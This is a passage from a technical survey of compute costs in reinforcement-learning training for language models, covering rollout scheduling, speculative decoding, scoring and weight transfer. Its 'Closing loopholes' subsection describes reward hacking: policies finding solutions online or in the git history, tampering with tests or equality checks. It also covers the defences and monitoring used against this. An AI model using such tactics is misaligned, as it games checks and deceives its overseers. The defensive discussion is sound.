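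With the 25 percent surplus that Gao and colleagues used in one test, each short round in the running example would start 80 prompts with 10 rollouts each, or 800 rollouts instead of 512. It would keep eight rollouts for each of the first 64 prompts to finish and postpone the other 16. After four short rounds, the 64 postponed prompts would fill one long round. The five rounds would use 320 prompts in total, the same as five ordinary steps.

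The extra rollouts add less time than their number suggests, because the GPU reads the weights once for all of them. Gao and colleagues found that the time per token was nearly the same in short and long rounds, although the short ones needed more memory. In a coding test with the 14-billion-parameter model, the method made the longest response in the short rounds up to 8.9 times shorter and sped up five steps by a factor of 1.48.

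The complete system also adjusts how it divides the model among GPUs to suit the current response lengths. As GPUs run out of rollouts to generate, it has them compute gradients for finished prompts, but it updates the weights only after all the rollouts are finished. The system was 2.03 to 2.56 times as fast as verl in tests on up to 128 H800 GPUs with models of 7 to 32 billion parameters.

All of RollPacker's training data comes from the current policy. Gao and colleagues argue that the method only changes the order of the samples, since every prompt eventually enters an update. But some rollouts never do, because a short round leaves out the two slowest of ten attempts at a problem. If long attempts fail more often than short ones, the remaining eight make the policy look more successful than it is. Accuracy in their tests followed almost the same curve as in ordinary synchronous training,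 so any such bias seems to have been small there.

Zhou and colleagues also start more rollouts than they need, but their method, APRIL, saves the unfinished text and continues it in the next step. They needed 256 rollouts per step and requested 512, using 64 prompts instead of 32. Once 256 had finished, the system stopped the others and began the update. Because GRPO compares rollouts of the same prompt, the system can also hold back finished rollouts until the rest of their group finishes.

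With GRPO, APRIL generated 24 to 35 percent more tokens per second for a 4-billion-parameter model, depending on the dataset, and 26 to 44 percent more for an 8-billion-parameter model. With DAPO, the gains were only 8 to 11 percent. These figures cover only the generation phase. If that phase took 90 percent of a step, the largest gain, 44 percent, would make the whole step 1.38 times as fast.

As a side effect, about 40 percent of the tokens in later steps came from rollouts that an earlier policy had begun. A single rollout could mix text from several policies, though Zhou and colleagues saw none that spanned more than five versions. Most of the learning curves were nearly identical with and without APRIL, and some runs with it ended 7 to 8 percent higher on AIME 2024. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so this is weak evidence that older samples help. The results do suggest that a moderate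 amount of old text does little harm to training, which is also the premise of systems that remove the barrier between generation and training altogether.

### Checking several tokens in one pass

Speculative decoding uses the arithmetic capacity that ordinary decoding leaves idle. A fast method drafts the next few tokens, and the policy then processes the whole draft in one pass, as a trainer does with a finished text. That pass takes about as long as producing one token, because the GPU reads the weights and the KV cache once in either case.

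If the draft is a piece of existing text, the system samples a token from the policy's own probabilities at each position and compares it with the draft. It continues until the two differ, then keeps the policy's token and discards the rest of the draft. If the first three of four drafted tokens match, one pass produces four tokens, counting the policy's own token at the fourth position. Every token comes from the policy's probabilities, so the rollouts have the same distribution as with ordinary decoding, and the update needs no correction for the speedup.

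The gain depends on how often the draft is right. If the policy agrees with each of $k$ drafted tokens with probability $a$, independently of the others, the expected number of tokens per pass is

$$1 + a + a^2 + \dots + a^k = \frac{1-a^{k+1}}{1-a}$$

With four drafted tokens, this gives 3.4 tokens per pass for $a = 0.8$ and 1.9 for $a = 0.5$.

A small second model can write the drafts, but it takes up GPU memory and becomes less accurate as training changes the policy. The TLT system therefore uses GPUs that have finished their rollouts to keep adapting the drafting model to the policy. Gholipour and colleagues list a speedup of 1.7 to 2.1 times for training as a whole. He and colleagues developed RhymeRL, which copies its drafts from the policy's earlier answers to the same prompt. They found that the policy could reuse 75 to 95 percent of the tokens from the previous pass through the dataset,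 because each update changes the policy only slightly. RhymeRL drafts more tokens after successful guesses and fewer after failed ones.

RhymeRL was up to 2.6 times as fast as existing systems, partly because of the drafts it copies from earlier responses to the same prompt. It also uses the lengths of earlier responses to pair long rollouts in one step with short ones in the next, so that every GPU gets a similar amount of work. Gao and colleagues point out that this scheduling relies on weights that are one step old. The drafts aren't available on the first pass through a dataset, because there are no earlier responses to copy.

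Large batches reduce the benefit because they already use much of the GPU's arithmetic capacity. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured this in *WAR*, using a 32-billion-parameter model that worked on software engineering tasks. Their drafting method looks up the most recent tokens in stored rollouts and copies what came next. With four prompts per step and eight rollouts each, it increased decoding speed by 48 percent. With 64 prompts, the same number as in the running example, the increase was only 5 percent, although the policy accepted more drafted tokens per pass than with small batches. In a separate test with fixed text lengths, drafting slowed decoding when the batch size exceeded 16.

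Speculative decoding is therefore most useful near the end of the generation phase, when only the stragglers remain. Xu and colleagues switch drafting on or off for each copy of the model depending on how many rollouts it is decoding.

Storing the weights or the cache in fewer bits also speeds up each pass, but the generator and trainer may then compute different probabilities for the same token.

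### Choosing where each request runs

Xu and colleagues used tasks with many turns. In each turn, the policy writes a command, a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) runs it, and the policy reads the result. A single rollout can grow to tens of thousands of tokens. The GPU must recompute the KV cache for the whole text if the next turn goes to a different copy of the model, or if the cache was deleted to make room for another rollout.

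verl normally sends a new rollout to the copy with the fewest requests and later turns to the same copy. With four or eight prompts per step, more than 90 percent of the earlier text was still in the cache when the policy needed it again. With 64 prompts, this fell to about 10 percent.

When many requests are waiting, WAR instead weighs how much of the text is already in each copy's cache, how many turns the rollout is likely to need, how busy each copy is, and how long the request has waited. Suppose one copy has 80 percent of a request's text in its cache and six requests in progress, while another has 20 percent and three requests. verl's rule would choose the second copy because it is less busy, but WAR chooses the first, which has less text to recompute.

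At 64 prompts, the new placement raised cache reuse to about 50 percent and increased decoding speed by 47 percent. Combined with speculative decoding, it increased decoding speed by 63 percent. For the smallest batch, the combination increased decoding speed by 32 percent, less than speculative decoding alone. Xu and colleagues ran each setting for only five training steps on 16 H100 GPUs and kept only runs whose workload was within 5 percent of the baseline. They did not measure whether the trained models reached the same quality.

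A shorter generation phase can be misleading if rollouts end early. A sandbox shuts down if it receives no command for too long, which ends its rollout. In one experiment, removing waiting time from the scheduling rule shortened the generation phase by 47 percent at 64 prompts, but the policy also produced 41 percent fewer tokens because many rollouts had ended early.

NVIDIA (2026), which sells the GPUs for such work, promotes similar routing in its Dynamo software, based on both cache reuse and the load on each worker. The company claims that this reduces repeated computation and helps teams complete training steps faster. However, *Reinforcement Learning*, NVIDIA's guide to using the software, labels most of the connections to training libraries experimental and advises developers to measure a baseline, such as cache reuse or the imbalance between workers, before they add Dynamo. It recommends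 keeping the existing setup for a single worker with no routing problem.

### Skipping prompts that would teach nothing

Even with faster decoding, a system can spend GPU time on rollouts it never trains on. DAPO discards groups in which every response gets the same reward, but only after generating them. If it discards 60 percent of groups, the system must generate 160 to obtain 64 useful ones, which in the running example raises generation from 3.8 to 9.5 GPU-hours.

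A system can avoid some of this work by predicting which prompts will be useless. GRESO makes this prediction from each prompt's past rewards and skips unpromising prompts before generating any samples for them. In the comparison by Gholipour and colleagues, it needed 3.35 times fewer rollouts with no loss of quality, on models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Generation became 2.4 times as fast, and training as a whole became 2.0 times as fast. If the other phases did not change, these speedups imply that generation had previously taken about 86 percent of the time. Generation time fell by less than the number of rollouts, perhaps because even a small batch isn't finished until its longest sample is.

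MoPPS, another method in the comparison, keeps a running estimate of each prompt's difficulty. It used 75 to 79 percent fewer rollouts and made training 1.8 times as fast.

The predictions can become outdated as the policy improves. If the policy fails a problem in all eight attempts early in training, it may later solve that problem once or twice in eight, which would make the problem especially informative. Without retrying such problems, the system would gradually limit training to what the policy could already do, so it has to use some rollouts to check its old predictions.

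Gholipour and colleagues list prompt skipping and speculative decoding among the combinations that nobody has tested and that may conflict. The two methods' gains could multiply, since skipping prompts reduces the number of rollouts and speculative decoding reduces the time per token. One possible reason for a conflict is that drafts copied from earlier answers become less accurate if the policy has not seen a prompt for a long time. Methods that target the same idle GPUs have even less to gain from each other, since a system like TLT cannot save time that RollPacker has already saved. Among the methods aimed at long rollouts, Gholipour and colleagues found only one, TailSieve, whose developers had measured how much a second method added to the first.

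## What it costs to score the samples

Scoring usually takes much less time than generation. In the training runs that Gao and colleagues timed, it took 5 percent of the step time for mathematics, 7 percent when a language model judged the answers and 13 percent for code. In all three, scoring began after the policy had finished generating. If the policy uses tools, the system also has to run an environment for the whole rollout, and a developer has to build that environment before training starts.

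Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1*, a June 2026 technical report, describes scorers ranging from a simple answer check to a software repository with its own tests. The model has about a trillion parameters and uses 35 billion of them for each token. Microsoft AI trained separate versions for science and mathematics, for coding and tool use, and for helpfulness and safety, then combined them.

### Checking a final answer

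The scorer that uses the least compute extracts the final answer from a rollout and compares it with a stored one. Microsoft AI uses programs such as SymPy, a symbolic mathematics library that can recognise $x(x+1)$ and $x^2+x$ as the same expression. The check runs on a CPU, and Gao and colleagues stop it if it takes longer than two seconds. Because each check needs only one rollout, the system can check finished answers while the GPUs are still generating others. Once generation ends, the update has to wait only for the check of the last rollout.

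Preparing the answers takes far more work. Microsoft AI processed millions of documents, including textbooks, academic papers and forum discussions, into more than 5 million problems. It rewrote most multiple-choice questions as open questions, because a policy can earn rewards by guessing among the choices. Four models of differing ability then attempted each problem several times to establish its difficulty. When the strongest model rarely reached the listed answer, a judge compared that answer with the model's most common one, with the two shown in random order. If the judge chose the model's answer, Microsoft AI dropped the problem, because the listed answer was probably wrong.

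### Reward models

A reward model needs GPUs, but it reads a finished answer in one pass instead of writing a long text. In the running example, a 32-billion-parameter reward model would read a step's 16.4 million tokens in about 0.7 GPU-hours if it reached 40 percent of peak speed, as the trainer does. Generating those tokens takes 3.8 GPU-hours.

For a rough market price, Asianet Newsable's *Microsoft's Nadella Unveils Microsoft-Decision 1, A New AI Model For Fast Decisions* gives $0.042 per million input tokens for a 9-billion-parameter scoring model. At that price, reading all the rollouts in a step would cost about 69 cents. Microsoft sells this model for classification and routing, not as a reward model for training, and it is less than a third the size of the model in the example.

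Microsoft AI's own reward model is as large as the policy, since it comes from the same base model. It reads the conversation followed by $k$ candidate answers and gives each a score from 1 to 5. Seeing the answers together makes the scores easier to compare, but every score after the first is noisier because the model generates them in sequence. Microsoft AI therefore calls the model $k$ times and rotates the answers so that each comes first once:

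$$(y_1, y_2, \dots, y_k),\quad (y_2, \dots, y_k, y_1),\quad \dots,\quad (y_k, y_1, \dots, y_{k-1})$$

Each call generates only one token, the score of the first answer. The reward for that answer is the probability the model assigns to a score of 5.

Scoring $k$ answers therefore takes $k$ calls, the same number as scoring each answer separately. But each call includes all $k$ answers, so the model processes $k^2$ answers in total. For eight answers, it processes 64 answers over 8 calls. The calls can share a KV cache only for the conversation, because their text differs from the first answer onwards.

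In the running example, this method would take 512 calls and 4,096 readings per step. If the reward model read only a 1,000-token final answer from each rollout, it would read 4.1 million tokens and take less than 0.2 GPU-hours. If it read all 32,000 tokens of every rollout, it would read 131 million tokens and take about 5.9 GPU-hours, more than generation takes. Leaving out the reasoning therefore affects compute much more than the number of calls does.

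A comparison also cannot start until all its answers are complete. Microsoft AI's software scores answers that don't need comparing in the process that manages a single rollout, and scores comparisons in the process that manages the whole group. One long rollout can therefore delay its group's rewards, but the system can keep scoring other groups.

### Language models as judges

A judge is a language model with written grading instructions. Developers can change what it rewards by editing the instructions, whereas changing a reward model usually means collecting new human comparisons and retraining it. For this reason, Microsoft AI uses judges alongside its reward model.

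To score how well an answer follows instructions, Microsoft AI has the judge assess each requirement separately and averages the scores from several passes. With five requirements and three passes, each answer takes 15 judgments, so the 512 rollouts in the running example take 7,680. If the judge writes out its reasoning before each verdict, generating that text takes additional compute.

Microsoft AI avoids some of these calls by using ordinary programs to check requirements such as a word limit, and by giving unsafe answers the minimum reward without grading their quality. For factual questions, it searches for and verifies the facts before training and prepares reference answers from them, so the judge doesn't need to search during a training step.

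Systems often reserve GPUs for the judge so that it can score finished answers while the policy is still generating others. Gao and colleagues found that a GPU reserved for a 7-billion-parameter judge averaged only 22.6 percent utilisation, because the judge received answers in small batches. They moved the judge to the GPUs generating rollouts, which have spare arithmetic capacity. To leave room for the policy's KV cache, they kept most of the judge's layers in host memory and copied them to the GPU as needed.

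### Running tests on code

For competitive programming, the scorer runs the policy's program on a set of test cases. Microsoft AI collected 160,000 such problems, each with limits on running time and memory, and confirmed that the reference solutions passed the tests. The tests use CPUs, so they can run while the GPUs generate other answers. However, a program that never finishes can delay the training step.

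Gao and colleagues initially gave each test case up to 30 seconds. About 5 percent of prompts reached the limit, and those programs earned no reward anyway. The delay became more noticeable once RollPacker had shortened generation, when scoring rose from 13 to about 22 percent of training time. They therefore based the limit on $T_{\text{correct}}$, the longest time that any correct program had needed for that test so far:

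$$T_{\text{limit}} = \min\left(\max(2,\ 1.5\,T_{\text{correct}}),\ 30\right)\ \text{seconds}$$

If the slowest correct program took 4 seconds, the system stops later programs after 6. A correct but unusually slow program could therefore get no reward, although the 50 percent margin makes that less likely. The shorter time limits, sharing GPUs between the policy and the judge, and scoring answers during generation together sped up training by an average of 23.9 percent.

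In software engineering tasks, the policy edits an existing codebase, and the scorer then runs the project's tests. Some tests must go from failing to passing, which shows that the change solved the problem. Others passed before the change and must still pass.

### Long tasks with tools

These tasks run in containers, which are isolated environments with their own files and installed software. Microsoft AI starts a fresh container for each task and destroys it afterwards, so one attempt cannot leave changes behind for the next. The container already holds the right version of the code and everything needed to run it, so nothing has to be installed at the start of the rollout. It has no network access by default.

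Other systems reuse their environments. In *MintAct* (2026), which describes an agent that works with visual interfaces, each rollout takes an idle environment from a pool and returns it at the end. This avoids creating a new environment for each rollout, but the system needs a reliable way to reset each one between uses.

Tasks in desktop applications need more than a container. The training described in *Mage-VL-Cowork* (2026) required CPUs, memory for a whole operating system and the ability to run one virtual machine inside another, and some attempts took more than 40 minutes. The developers therefore managed the desktop machines separately from the GPUs and let training continue with whichever tasks had finished.

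Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, shows a Microsoft AI chart of how long rollouts took in a production run, based on a million rollouts from one day.

| Type of task | Median duration | Turns |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 2 minutes | 1 |
| Questions about images | 2 minutes | 1 |
| Mathematics and science | 7 minutes | 1 |
| Tool use | 12 minutes | 13 |
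| Competitive programming | 34 minutes | 1 |
| Web research | 51 minutes | 89 |
| Web development | 58 minutes | 104 |
| Software engineering | 93 minutes | 249 |

Rollouts can be long for reasons other than tool use. Competitive programming took 34 minutes in a single turn, nearly three times as long as tool use with 13 turns. In software engineering, the median duration divided by the number of turns is about 22 seconds, so most of the length comes from the number of turns rather than a few slow commands. The durations don't separate the time the policy spent writing in each turn from the time it spent waiting for a tool.

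With rollouts this long, a system needs many containers at once. Suppose the running example used software engineering tasks and had to complete 512 rollouts every 28 minutes, its generation time on eight GPUs. If each rollout took 93 minutes, it would need about 1,700 containers running at once. The GPUs would also have to process far more text, because the policy reads the output of every tool. Microsoft AI reduces the computation needed to reread earlier text by reusing cached work for 97 to 98 percent of it in its production runs.

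A time limit reduces the number of containers but excludes some solutions. *Li²SAO* (2026) trains a coding agent in separate containers and stops each rollout after 300 turns or one hour. A one-hour limit would have stopped more than half of the software engineering rollouts in Microsoft AI's production run. The difference in rollout duration may come partly from the models and hardware, since a slower generator takes longer on the same task.

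Adding GPUs for generation does not always remove the bottleneck. *PEARL* (2026) measured an 8-billion-parameter model on SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems. Rollouts took 81.8 percent of the running time, even though they had four times as many GPUs as training.

Some developers run tools on separate machines that they can scale independently. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a system that separates tool execution from generation and training. The system processed more than 80 million rollouts across twelve production jobs.

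Container failures can also produce false scores. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) warns that a rollout may receive a low reward because its container crashed or its file system failed. Suppose two of eight rollouts solve a problem, but the container of one crashes before the tests run. Under GRPO, that rollout gets an advantage of −0.38 instead of 1.73, so training discourages a correct solution. The other successful rollout gets 2.65 instead of 1.73. The Solar developers filter out rollouts affected by these failures and then repair the group size.

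### Building environments before training

Microsoft AI built its software engineering environments from pull requests, which are proposed changes to a codebase. Each accepted pull request provides a problem with a known solution, but very few are suitable for training.

| Stage | Number remaining | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Public pull requests on GitHub | 102 million | – |
| Suitable candidates | 4.87 million | 4.8% |
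| Environment built | 2.08 million | 43% |
| Usable tests | 745,452 | 36% |
| Verified | 265,617 | 36% |

The first filter keeps changes that the project merged into its main branch and that affect fewer than 15 files. Each change must include code and tests and link to a report of the problem it solves. Scoring requires the tests, and the report is often the only description of the task.

Next, a language model reads each project and writes instructions for building a container with the required software. More than half the candidates fail here because of missing dependencies or other errors.

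The third stage runs the tests twice, first with only the new tests added and then with the accepted solution as well. At least one test must fail the first time and pass the second, because otherwise the tests cannot distinguish a solved problem from an unsolved one.

Finally, Microsoft AI repeats the check in the system it uses for training, where network access, memory and time limits may differ. An empty solution must fail and the accepted solution must pass, each in several trials. This stage also removes environments whose tests give different results when nothing has changed, since these would reward or penalise the policy at random.

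Only about one in 384 of the original pull requests survived, and even those could have poor task descriptions. Some were little more than "fix things", so the policy would have had to guess what the tests required. Microsoft AI uses another language model to inspect each environment and rewrite unclear descriptions. It also creates new problems from environments that work but failed the quality checks.

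The cluster has about 30,000 CPU cores. Microsoft AI reports that the pipeline, using 10,000 cores and up to 12 million language-model tokens per minute, produced about 20 environments per minute that passed grading. That is about 8 core-hours and up to 600,000 tokens per successful environment, including the work on failed candidates. Tokens limited the speed, not CPUs. At this rate, 265,617 environments would take about nine days, or about 26 days if the 20 per minute refers to the 745,452 environments with usable tests.

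Microsoft AI uses these 600,000 tokens before training, and the total does not grow with the number of rollouts. It typically samples 128 rollouts for each problem it trains on, so a single use of the environment works out to about 4,700 tokens per rollout. That figure falls each time a later run uses the environment. A small project that trains only one model on each environment a few times spreads the tokens over fewer rollouts.

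Laboratories can also buy environments. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, report that a copy of a website for training agents often costs about $20,000 and that OpenAI has bought hundreds. At that price, 200 copies would cost $4 million, but the buyer pays only once and can reuse them for later models. They also report that more than 35 companies sell environments of various kinds, and that many of these companies supply them under exclusive contracts.

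Besides buying the environment, laboratories hire people such as doctors, lawyers and finance specialists, usually for at least three months, to write the tasks, the expected solutions and the scoring rules. Some of these people also grade the models' answers.

Public data is a cheaper source of coding tasks. Kourabi and Patel report that SWE-rebench, an automated pipeline, turned 450,000 pull requests into 21,336 tasks, a yield of 4.7 percent. Microsoft AI verified a similar share, 5.5 percent, of its 4.87 million candidates. Kourabi and Patel also report that DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub to train its V3.2 model.

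### Closing loopholes

A policy can sometimes earn a reward without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. Microsoft AI's software tasks come from public projects, so the accepted solution is often online, where the policy could find it. To prevent this, Microsoft AI blocks network access or allows only what the task requires.

The solution may also be inside the container, in the project's stored history. Microsoft AI deletes only the history added after the task's starting point, because the earlier history contains information that a programmer could legitimately use.

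The policy can also tamper with the tests. Microsoft AI keeps the new tests out of the container until scoring begins and restores any test files that the policy has changed. The policy can still cheat in other ways, such as by changing the testing software itself or how the program decides whether two values are equal. A language model therefore reviews rollouts for suspicious behaviour, people examine the cases it flags, and engineers keep adding protections. Unlike most of the work of building the environments, this continues during training.

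Reward models can also reward answers they shouldn't. Microsoft AI found that its reward model gave at least 3 out of 5 to 87.8 percent of the answers that a separate check flagged for breaking its safety policy. Adding the two scores would have let good writing compensate for unsafe content, so Microsoft AI instead gives the minimum reward to any answer that fails the safety check. This requires an extra judgment for each answer.

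According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI's wider monitoring of models that use tools looks for behaviour such as unauthorised access and data theft, and adds an estimated 20 percent to the inference compute it covers.

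## Sending new weights to the generators

After each update, a generator on separate GPUs still has the old weights. In the running example, the trainer has to send it 64 GB of new ones. A fast network link can carry that in little more than a second, but the whole procedure often takes much longer, partly because the trainer and generator store the weights differently.

### From one layout to another

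Hao, Hegde and colleagues (2026), in *Large-Scale Sharded Weight Transfer with Ray Direct Transport (RDT) in vLLM*, follow a weight on its way into vLLM. LMSYS's *Updating 1T parameters in seconds* (2026) describes the pause around such a transfer in SGLang, another inference engine. A typical update has seven steps:

1. The generator pauses, or keeps writing while the new weights arrive.
2. The trainer's GPUs exchange their slices to rebuild complete matrices, usually a few at a time to save memory.
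3. The trainer converts the names and shapes to a shared format, usually the one Hugging Face uses for model files.
4. The network carries the matrices to the generator.
5. Each generator GPU rearranges the matrices and keeps its own part. vLLM, for example, merges the query, key and value matrices of an attention layer into one.
6. If the generator uses 8-bit or 4-bit weights, it converts the numbers and arranges them as its GPU code expects. SGLang does this once, after all the weights have arrived.
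7. The generator discards or keeps its KV cache and resumes.

### The shortest possible time

A 400-gigabit link carries 50 GB per second. At 2 bytes per parameter, one copy of the weights therefore takes at least

$$\frac{64\ \text{GB}}{50\ \text{GB/s}} \approx 1.3\ \text{s} \qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{2{,}000\ \text{GB}}{50\ \text{GB/s}} = 40\ \text{s}$$

for 32 billion and a trillion parameters, respectively.

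Sending seven copies of the smaller model one after another would take 9 seconds. In a broadcast tree, machines that have the weights pass them on, so the number of copies doubles each round. Reaching all seven receivers takes three rounds, or 3.8 seconds. If the machines forward each piece of the weights as soon as it arrives, the total time approaches the 1.3 seconds needed for a single copy.

Large clusters also have many links. Hao and colleagues tested Kimi K2, Moonshot AI's trillion-parameter model, on 32 training machines and 16 generation machines, each able to send or receive 400 GB per second. Every four generation machines shared one copy of the model, so its 2 TB of weights could in theory reach them in 1.25 seconds. But the software sent the model's eight groups of layers one after another, because receiving them all at once could have exhausted the generators' memory. Four training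 machines had to send each 250 GB group to all four copies, which takes at least 0.625 seconds, or 5 seconds for all eight groups. The measured time was 7.53 seconds.

### Where the extra time goes

*LlamaRL* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenRLHF took 111.65 seconds to update the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model. A single 400-gigabit-per-second link could carry the model's 140 GB of weights in 2.8 seconds. The paper attributes the delay to reloading the weights, not to the network. In Meta's own system, also called LlamaRL, GPUs write their slices of the weights directly into other GPUs' memory. Updates took 1.15 seconds for a 70-billion-parameter model and 2.31 seconds for a 405-billion-parameter one.

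Hao and colleagues sped up weight transfer for Qwen3-235B, a mixture-of-experts model, in stages. On two training and two generation machines, an ordinary broadcast took 64.72 seconds and sent the whole model to every generator GPU, although each GPU kept only part of it.

The time fell to 25.02 seconds when all the training GPUs sent weights and each generator GPU received only its own part. The trainer was still assembling about 37,000 mostly small matrices one by one, and every training GPU received all of them. Leaving the experts in place and exchanging other slices only among GPUs that held the same layers reduced the time to 5.61 seconds. Overlapping the gathering, sending and loading reduced it to 3.49 seconds.

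To send only the necessary parts of the weights, the trainer has to determine which parts each generator GPU will keep, and the rules for this differ between models. Hao and colleagues therefore run vLLM's loading code once on placeholders that have the right shapes but contain no data. The system records each operation and repeats it on the real weights at every update.

### Choosing a transport

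The usual transport is a broadcast through NCCL, NVIDIA's communication library. In the interface that vLLM (2026) provides, one training process and all the generator processes join a single group. Hugging Face found NCCL broadcast in ten of the sixteen libraries it examined and gives a latency of about 100 to 500 milliseconds for models with 7 billion parameters or more. The range fits the smallest of these models, since one link needs 280 milliseconds to send 14 GB, but the running example needs more than one second over one link.

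Each message takes time to set up, so some libraries pack matrices into larger buckets before broadcasting them. Hugging Face lists a time of about 20 milliseconds for verl's bucketed broadcast but doesn't give the model size. Sending 14 GB that fast would require fourteen 400-gigabit links, so the figure probably applies to a smaller transfer or to faster connections within one machine.

With remote direct memory access (RDMA), one machine writes into another's memory without involving the other's processor. Each pair of GPUs can transfer weights independently, unlike in a broadcast. LMSYS compared the two methods on H100 machines by measuring how long the generator was paused.

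| Model | Parameters | Broadcast | RDMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-Z1 | 9 billion | 0.7 s | 0.7 s |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 30 billion | 2.5 s | 4.2 s |
| Qwen3-30B | 30 billion | 2.7 s | 2.2 s |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 106 billion | 5.0 s | 2.6 s |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 10.8 s | 3.2 s |
| GLM-5 | 744 billion | 58.3 s | 8.5 s |
| Kimi K2, 8-bit | 1 trillion | 53.3 s | 7.2 s |

The larger tests also used more machines. RDMA brought little or no benefit for the smallest models, because the trainer must first load the weights into a copy of the generator's layout in host memory. For Kimi K2, this copy takes 32 GB per training GPU. LMSYS keeps the copy in host memory permanently because registering GPU memory with the network card for each update took tens of seconds. The broadcast of Qwen3-235B took 10.8 seconds in these tests and 64.72 seconds in Hao's, so the hardware and software matter as much as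 the choice of transport.

*fabric-lib* (2025) reports the shortest transfer time at this scale, 1.3 seconds to send Kimi K2's weights from 256 training GPUs to 128 generator GPUs. It computes which GPU sends which weights where only once, before training. LMSYS considers this approach much more complex to use than its own.

Broadcast can still be fast with careful engineering. Moonshot AI's checkpoint-engine copies weights from host memory to the GPUs and broadcasts them in buckets, from which each generator GPU copies its part. It overlaps these stages where memory allows. *checkpoint-engine 0.4.0* (2026) reports that a weight update for the 8-bit version of Kimi K2 took 14.36 seconds on 16 H20 GPUs and 16.04 seconds on 256, an increase of 12 percent. *Checkpoint Engine*, the page for an earlier version, gives 21.50 seconds on 256 GPUs. Moonshot AI also reports about 20 seconds across thousands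 of GPUs. The benchmark starts from a stored checkpoint, so it excludes gathering weights from a trainer.

However, a broadcast group has fixed members, and one slow receiver can stall it. Prime Intellect, the developer of the prime-rl library, argues that this makes it almost impossible at scale to replace failed machines or add new ones during a run. Point-to-point transfers avoid the problem. In a test with a 32-billion-parameter model, Hao and colleagues twice shut down one of four generators, and each time training continued with the other three until the fourth returned.

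When the trainer and generator share GPUs, they can pass weights through GPU memory instead of over the network, but slow software can still delay the update. *Efficient RL Training* describes optimisations that cut this update from 60 seconds to 7 for a 30-billion-parameter model on eight H100s, although the developers partly reconstructed these timings afterwards.

Files are the simplest option and work between machines that have no direct connection. But according to *Laminar* (2025), converting one 4 GB piece of a 32-billion-parameter model into file format took about 8 seconds. The running example has sixteen such pieces, so a single process would need more than two minutes to convert them before sending anything. LMSYS estimates that updating a trillion-parameter model through files takes several minutes. Laminar avoids files by passing weights between machines through host memory.

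### When to interrupt generation

The libraries in Hugging Face's survey interrupt the generator at four different points.

| Generation stops | Unfinished rollouts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Between two tokens | Continue with the new weights | PipelineRL |
| At once, by cancelling requests | Resume later from the text so far | SkyRL |
| When current rollouts end | Finish with the old weights | AReaL |
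| When the whole batch ends | None remain | OAT |

Waiting for current rollouts to finish can take far longer than the transfer. In the running example, a full-length rollout that has just begun would delay the update by at least 11 minutes. Other GPUs may run out of work long before then, because the generator accepts no new rollouts while it waits.

Hugging Face puts the gap for switching weights between tokens at only 1 to 10 milliseconds. For large models, switching that quickly requires the new weights to be in GPU memory already, which takes another 64 GB in the running example. The open-instruct library has an option that avoids the second copy by replacing one matrix at a time during generation. A token may then pass through new weights in some layers and old weights in others.

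Any rollout that continues after an update also has a KV cache computed with the old weights. The system in *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) clears the cache at every broadcast so that it never mixes results from different versions. The generator must then reprocess the unfinished texts. In the running example, 16 GB of cache holds about 61,000 tokens. Recomputing them would take one GPU about 10 seconds at 40 percent of its peak speed, nearly eight times as long as sending the weights over one link. Keeping the cache avoids this work, but new tokens then depend on keys and values from the old policy.

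### Sending only what changed

With LoRA, the generator already has the frozen weights and needs only the adapter. At the 0.6 percent share calculated earlier, the adapter for the running example would be about 0.4 GB and cross one link in 8 milliseconds. For a 744-billion-parameter model, LMSYS's *Miles v0.1* reports a 212 MB adapter, compared with about 1.5 TB for the full weights. The choice of transport or interruption point matters much less when the transfer is this small.

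Full training can also send less, because most of Adam's updates are too small to change a 16-bit weight. At a learning rate of 0.000001, Adam typically moves a weight by no more than about 0.000001 per step. For weights near 0.01, the gap between bfloat16 numbers is about 60 times as large, so only about one weight in 60 would round to a new value at each step. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *NeMo-DCR*, used this learning rate and found that 0.6 to 1.2 percent of weights changed per step in six models. A higher learning rate would change more weights.

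The saving is smaller than these percentages suggest because the trainer must also send each changed weight's position. With 4 bytes for the position and 2 for the value, sending 2 percent of the running example's weights would take 3.8 GB, or 6 percent of the full 64 GB. In *AReaL-DTE*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured a similar reduction. Under 2 percent of the weights changed per step, and the compressed files for a 30-billion-parameter model were about one sixteenth the size of full checkpoints.

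To find the changes, a system normally has to keep the previous weights for comparison. AReaL-DTE instead recalculates them by reversing the last Adam update:

$$\theta_{t-1} = \frac{\theta_t + \eta\,\hat{m}_t/(\sqrt{\hat{v}_t}+\epsilon)}{1-\eta\lambda}$$

Here $\theta_t$ is the current weight, $\eta$ the learning rate and $\lambda$ the weight decay. The terms $\hat{m}_t$ and $\hat{v}_t$ are Adam's bias-corrected averages of the gradient and its square, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. All of these are still in memory after the update. The system processes a few matrices at a time, so it never needs a full second copy of the weights.

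Computer arithmetic rounds its results, so the reconstruction may not match the old weights exactly. Jiang and colleagues keep the previous version in host memory and compare the stored bits. They want an exact match because each sparse update builds on the last, so an error would persist. For most changes, their system sends a mask of the bits to flip. If a weight's last four bits change from 0001 to 0010, the mask is 0011. Applying the mask twice would restore the old value, so after a failed transfer the system sends the new values instead.

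Peng and colleagues report that AReaL-DTE was up to 7.6 times as fast as ByteCheckpoint within a cluster and up to 19.9 times as fast between clusters. Compared with PULSE, another sparse method, it was up to 7.4 and 3.2 times as fast. ByteCheckpoint transfers complete checkpoints, so the comparison with it does not show that AReaL-DTE is faster than a fast broadcast or RDMA. Jiang and colleagues report that NeMo-DCR was about seven times as fast as AReaL-DTE on two Qwen3 models.

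Within a fast cluster, sending less data may not shorten the pause in generation. For GLM-4.7-Flash, the file-based method in Miles reduced each update from 62.4 GB to at most 0.83 GB, but generation still paused for 3 to 5 seconds while the engine loaded the combined weights. LMSYS's earlier broadcast of the full model took 2.5 seconds. The file-based method is meant for generators without a fast connection.

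### When synchronisation matters

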